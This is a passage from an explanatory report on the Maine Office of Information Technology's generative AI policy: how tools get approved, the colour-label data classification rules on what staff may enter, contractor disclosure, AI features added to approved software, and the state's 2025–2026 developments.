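If the request succeeds, MaineIT adds the tool and its approved use to a list on its internal website. The list covers the whole executive branch, so other agencies can presumably use the tool too. This is an improvement on the 2023 waiver, which each agency had to request for itself. Marine Resources would still need someone who reads French to check the translation.

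MaineIT prohibits any generative AI tool or use that is not on its approved list. The 2023 ban therefore remains the default, but agencies now have a standing process for getting tools and uses approved. An approval for translation alone would not let a biologist draft a grant application with the same tool. MaineIT also keeps a separate list of prohibited technologies and warns that a product's absence from that list does not mean it is approved.

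MaineIT's policy does not specify who gives final approval, how much risk is acceptable or how long an agency should expect to wait. The CISO probably makes the final decision, since the CISO can later remove a tool from the list, require extra safeguards or move staff to a statewide version. The CISO also resolves conflicts under the policy, so an agency that thinks the CISO has overrated a risk would have to complain to the same official, seek a waiver or ask the CIO, who interprets the policy.

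It is also unclear what the reviewers test, apart perhaps from compliance with the policy's six principles. The Maine Office of Information Technology has a general risk assessment policy, which follows a federal catalogue of security and privacy controls. That catalogue covers all kinds of information systems, so it is more useful for checking whether a translation tool leaks data than whether it translates well into French.

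A tool that costs money must also go through procurement. Specialists in architecture, cybersecurity, networking and cloud technology assess the technical side of the proposed product. MaineIT used this process more than 50 times in 2025 but did not report how many of the products involved AI. Technology projects in Maine can take more than a year to get from an idea to a signed contract, according to the Maine AI Task Force's *Full Report Draft* (2025). AI suppliers often replace their models faster than that, so an agency could sign a contract for a different model from the one MaineIT assessed.

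### What staff may enter

The limits on what staff can put into an approved tool depend on the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of colour labels for how freely people may share information. The Maine Office of Information Technology's *Data Classification Policy* dates from February 2023, four months before the moratorium, so the state already had the labels it needed for a narrower rule when it banned generative AI outright.

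White information can be released to the public. Green information is for state staff, and its release would do limited harm. Releasing Amber information would do serious harm, and releasing Red information would do severe or catastrophic harm, which can include loss of life. Each agency labels its own data, and the CISO settles disagreements.

The limits also depend on whether a tool is public or private. Public GenAI is open to anyone and may be trained on what users type. Private GenAI is a system that the state builds or buys and configures so that its data stays separate and only the state can access it. The same brand can be either. A free ChatGPT account is public, even if the user turns off training on their data, while an isolated version like the one in Massachusetts would probably count as private.

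| Document | Usual label | Approved public tool | Approved private tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published state report | White | Allowed | Allowed |
| Internal memo | Green | Barred | Allowed |
| Benefits file | Amber or Red | Barred | Barred |

The published report is the easiest of these cases, but MaineIT also bars staff from entering proprietary or copyrighted material into any generative AI tool. If a consulting firm wrote the report and kept the copyright, an employee could not ask a chatbot to summarize it, although anyone can read it online. MaineIT presumably meant the rule for other people's work, but taken literally it might also cover the state's own reports, because federal copyright law excludes only works of the federal government.

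An internal memo about moving offices would normally be Green, so an employee could shorten it with an approved private tool but not a public one. An agency must label a document according to its most sensitive information, so a single sentence about a named colleague's medical leave could make the whole memo Amber. MaineIT separately bars anything that Maine's Freedom of Access Act, the state's public records law, protects from disclosure, so even a Green memo can be off limits.

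A benefits file contains personal details, and often health or income records that federal law protects. It would be classified as Amber or Red, and no one may enter it into a generative AI tool. Removing the claimant's name might justify a lower label, since the classification policy takes into account how easily the data could identify a person. But a rare illness and the name of a small town can be enough to identify someone, and the GenAI Policy gives no instructions for anonymizing a file.

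MaineIT's February 2025 policy states that Amber and Red information must "never" be an input to a generative AI tool. It contains no exception for tools the state has formally approved, and every approved use is subject to the rest of the policy. Some news coverage in 2026 suggested that confidential data may go into a tool after formal approval, but no later revision of the policy is publicly known, so the stricter rule appears to be current.

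The confusion is understandable, though, because MaineIT defines private GenAI as a system that keeps the state's "sensitive data" separate, which is an odd requirement if nobody may put sensitive data into it. MaineIT may have been planning for a later change, or it may have used the word loosely. An agency could also request a waiver, but that would be an exception for a particular case, and approval of the tool would not automatically grant it.

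MaineIT is much stricter with AI tools than with ordinary software. A cloud company may hold Amber or Red data for the state if it has an acceptable outside audit and meets other conditions, such as keeping Red data in the continental United States. PRISM, the cloud system that took over payroll for all state employees in September 2025, handles their pay information and tax forms. A private AI tool could not receive any of those forms, even if it met all the same conditions.

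The extra caution makes sense for public tools, whose owners may train on the data, but it is harder to justify for private ones, which MaineIT defines as keeping the state's data separate. The Maine AI Task Force listed drafting records of customer interactions among the most promising uses of AI for public agencies in Maine, but in a benefits office those records are full of information that the rule bars staff from entering. Kansas's 2026 approach would make that use possible by allowing confidential data under strict conditions on the supplier.

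### Accounts and suppliers

To use an approved public tool, an employee must register with a state email address and use the account only for state business. They must then opt out of data sharing and turn off chat history. If the tool does not let them opt out, they must contact MaineIT before using it.

These steps separate work from personal use and reduce how much state data a supplier can keep or reuse. But they depend on each employee finding the right settings, and on the supplier not moving or resetting them. With a version bought for the whole state, an administrator could usually choose the settings once for everybody. This may be why MaineIT reserved the right to convert a listed tool to an "enterprise-based" one.

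Contractors must disclose any use of generative AI in creating an "information asset" for the executive branch. They must describe in particular the data they used as input, and undergo a risk assessment during procurement. For example, a firm that builds a permit system with an AI coding assistant would have to disclose it. As these assistants become common, nearly every software supplier will report using AI, so the description of the data will probably be more useful to MaineIT than the disclosure itself.

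It is less clear whether a consultant must declare using ChatGPT to write a report for the state. The GenAI Policy defines information assets as IT products, such as business applications and development tools, which would exclude the report. MaineIT's data classification policy defines the same term as a body of information in any form, which would include it. The GenAI Policy should be read using its own definition, so the consultant probably has no duty to declare. That seems like an oversight, since an invented statistic in a consultant's report could mislead an agency as badly as a bug in its software.

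### AI added to approved software

The process is weakest for software that MaineIT approved before the product included generative AI. When a supplier adds embedded GenAI, the product keeps its approval unless the CISO or CIO explicitly withdraws it. Word processors with new writing assistants therefore stay approved, which settles a question the moratorium left open.

Agencies normally can't use a new chatbot until MaineIT approves it, but they can use one added to an existing product until MaineIT prohibits it. This difference has little to do with risk, because the added chatbot may run on the same model and have access to far more of the state's files.

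Suppose an update to a benefits office's approved case-management software adds a button that summarizes a file, and the office's files are Amber or Red. MaineIT does not define "GenAI tool", so the software may or may not now count as one. If it does, a caseworker who clicks the button breaks the data rule. If it does not, because its main purpose is still managing cases, the strictest rule in the policy does not apply to some of the state's most sensitive records. The first reading fits the purpose of the rule better, and a careful caseworker would leave the button alone. But some features run automatically when a user opens a file, so the caseworker cannot choose whether to use them.

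MaineIT reviews approved tools at least once a year, or sooner if an agency learns that the supplier has changed its terms or added generative AI. Agency managers must tell MaineIT about relevant changes. This could work well if suppliers announce new features clearly and someone at the agency reads the announcements. Otherwise, a feature added the week after a review could run for almost a year before anyone assesses it. Suppliers must declare their use of AI during procurement. The policy does not require them to report features they add later, but a contract could.

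The rule makes good practical sense because MaineIT offered 443 applications on its self-service portal in 2025, including 162 added that year, and suppliers constantly update many such products. Suspending payroll software because it gained a writing assistant would do more harm than the assistant is likely to do. But MaineIT could keep the product approved and require agencies to leave new AI features off until someone has reviewed them. Not every supplier lets customers turn these features off, so MaineIT would need to make some exceptions.

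### Developments in 2025 and 2026

On 27 June, MaineIT (2025) advertised for a director of its AI Center of Excellence, a unit meant to lead the state's generative AI strategy and help agencies adopt the technology. The director would monitor AI inside existing systems, write guidelines for adding generative AI to them, recruit specialists and measure results. The job paid about $93,000 to $132,000 a year and called for at least ten years in strategic roles in AI or related fields, including five managing teams. MaineIT may have struggled to fill the job, since private companies often pay much more for that experience.

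Governor Mills's executive order of December 2024 gave the center's director a seat on the AI Task Force's technical advisory committee, six months before the advertisement. It is unclear whether anyone held the job then or whether MaineIT filled it later.

The Maine AI Task Force's report in the autumn of 2025 called for more people and more openness. The October draft recommended that every cabinet agency plan how to use AI and how to respond to AI's effects on the people the agency serves, and that all state employees be trained to use AI safely. Governor Janet Mills's office, announcing the final report, listed better planning and transparency about agencies' AI tools among the leading findings.

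The draft's most specific proposal on transparency was for the state to publish which AI tools it uses, for what purposes and with what safeguards, perhaps in a public registry that includes any evaluations. This would be a big change, because MaineIT publishes the products it has banned but lists the approved ones on an internal page. Residents can see that state employees may not use DeepSeek, but they can't see which chatbots are allowed. A public list might help attackers a little, but MaineIT could name the tools and their uses without giving technical details. No such registry is publicly known as of December 2026.

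In its annual report for 2024, MaineIT called the GenAI Policy a "landmark" and described plans for an AI framework. The report for 2025, published in February 2026, does not mention AI or the Center of Excellence. Work on AI may have continued, but the public has no official account of how many tools MaineIT approved or rejected in 2025. The same report shows that an acting CISO and an interim CIO held the two posts with the most control over the approved list.

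The 2025 report describes progress on data governance, which affects AI, though MaineIT did not make that connection. The state's Chief Data Officer has written a policy for the agency employees who serve as data stewards and is creating an online academy to train them. The first courses will cover basics such as data governance and data literacy. If they also teach stewards to label data correctly, they could prevent some mistakes that the AI rules cannot catch, such as a benefits file wrongly marked Green.
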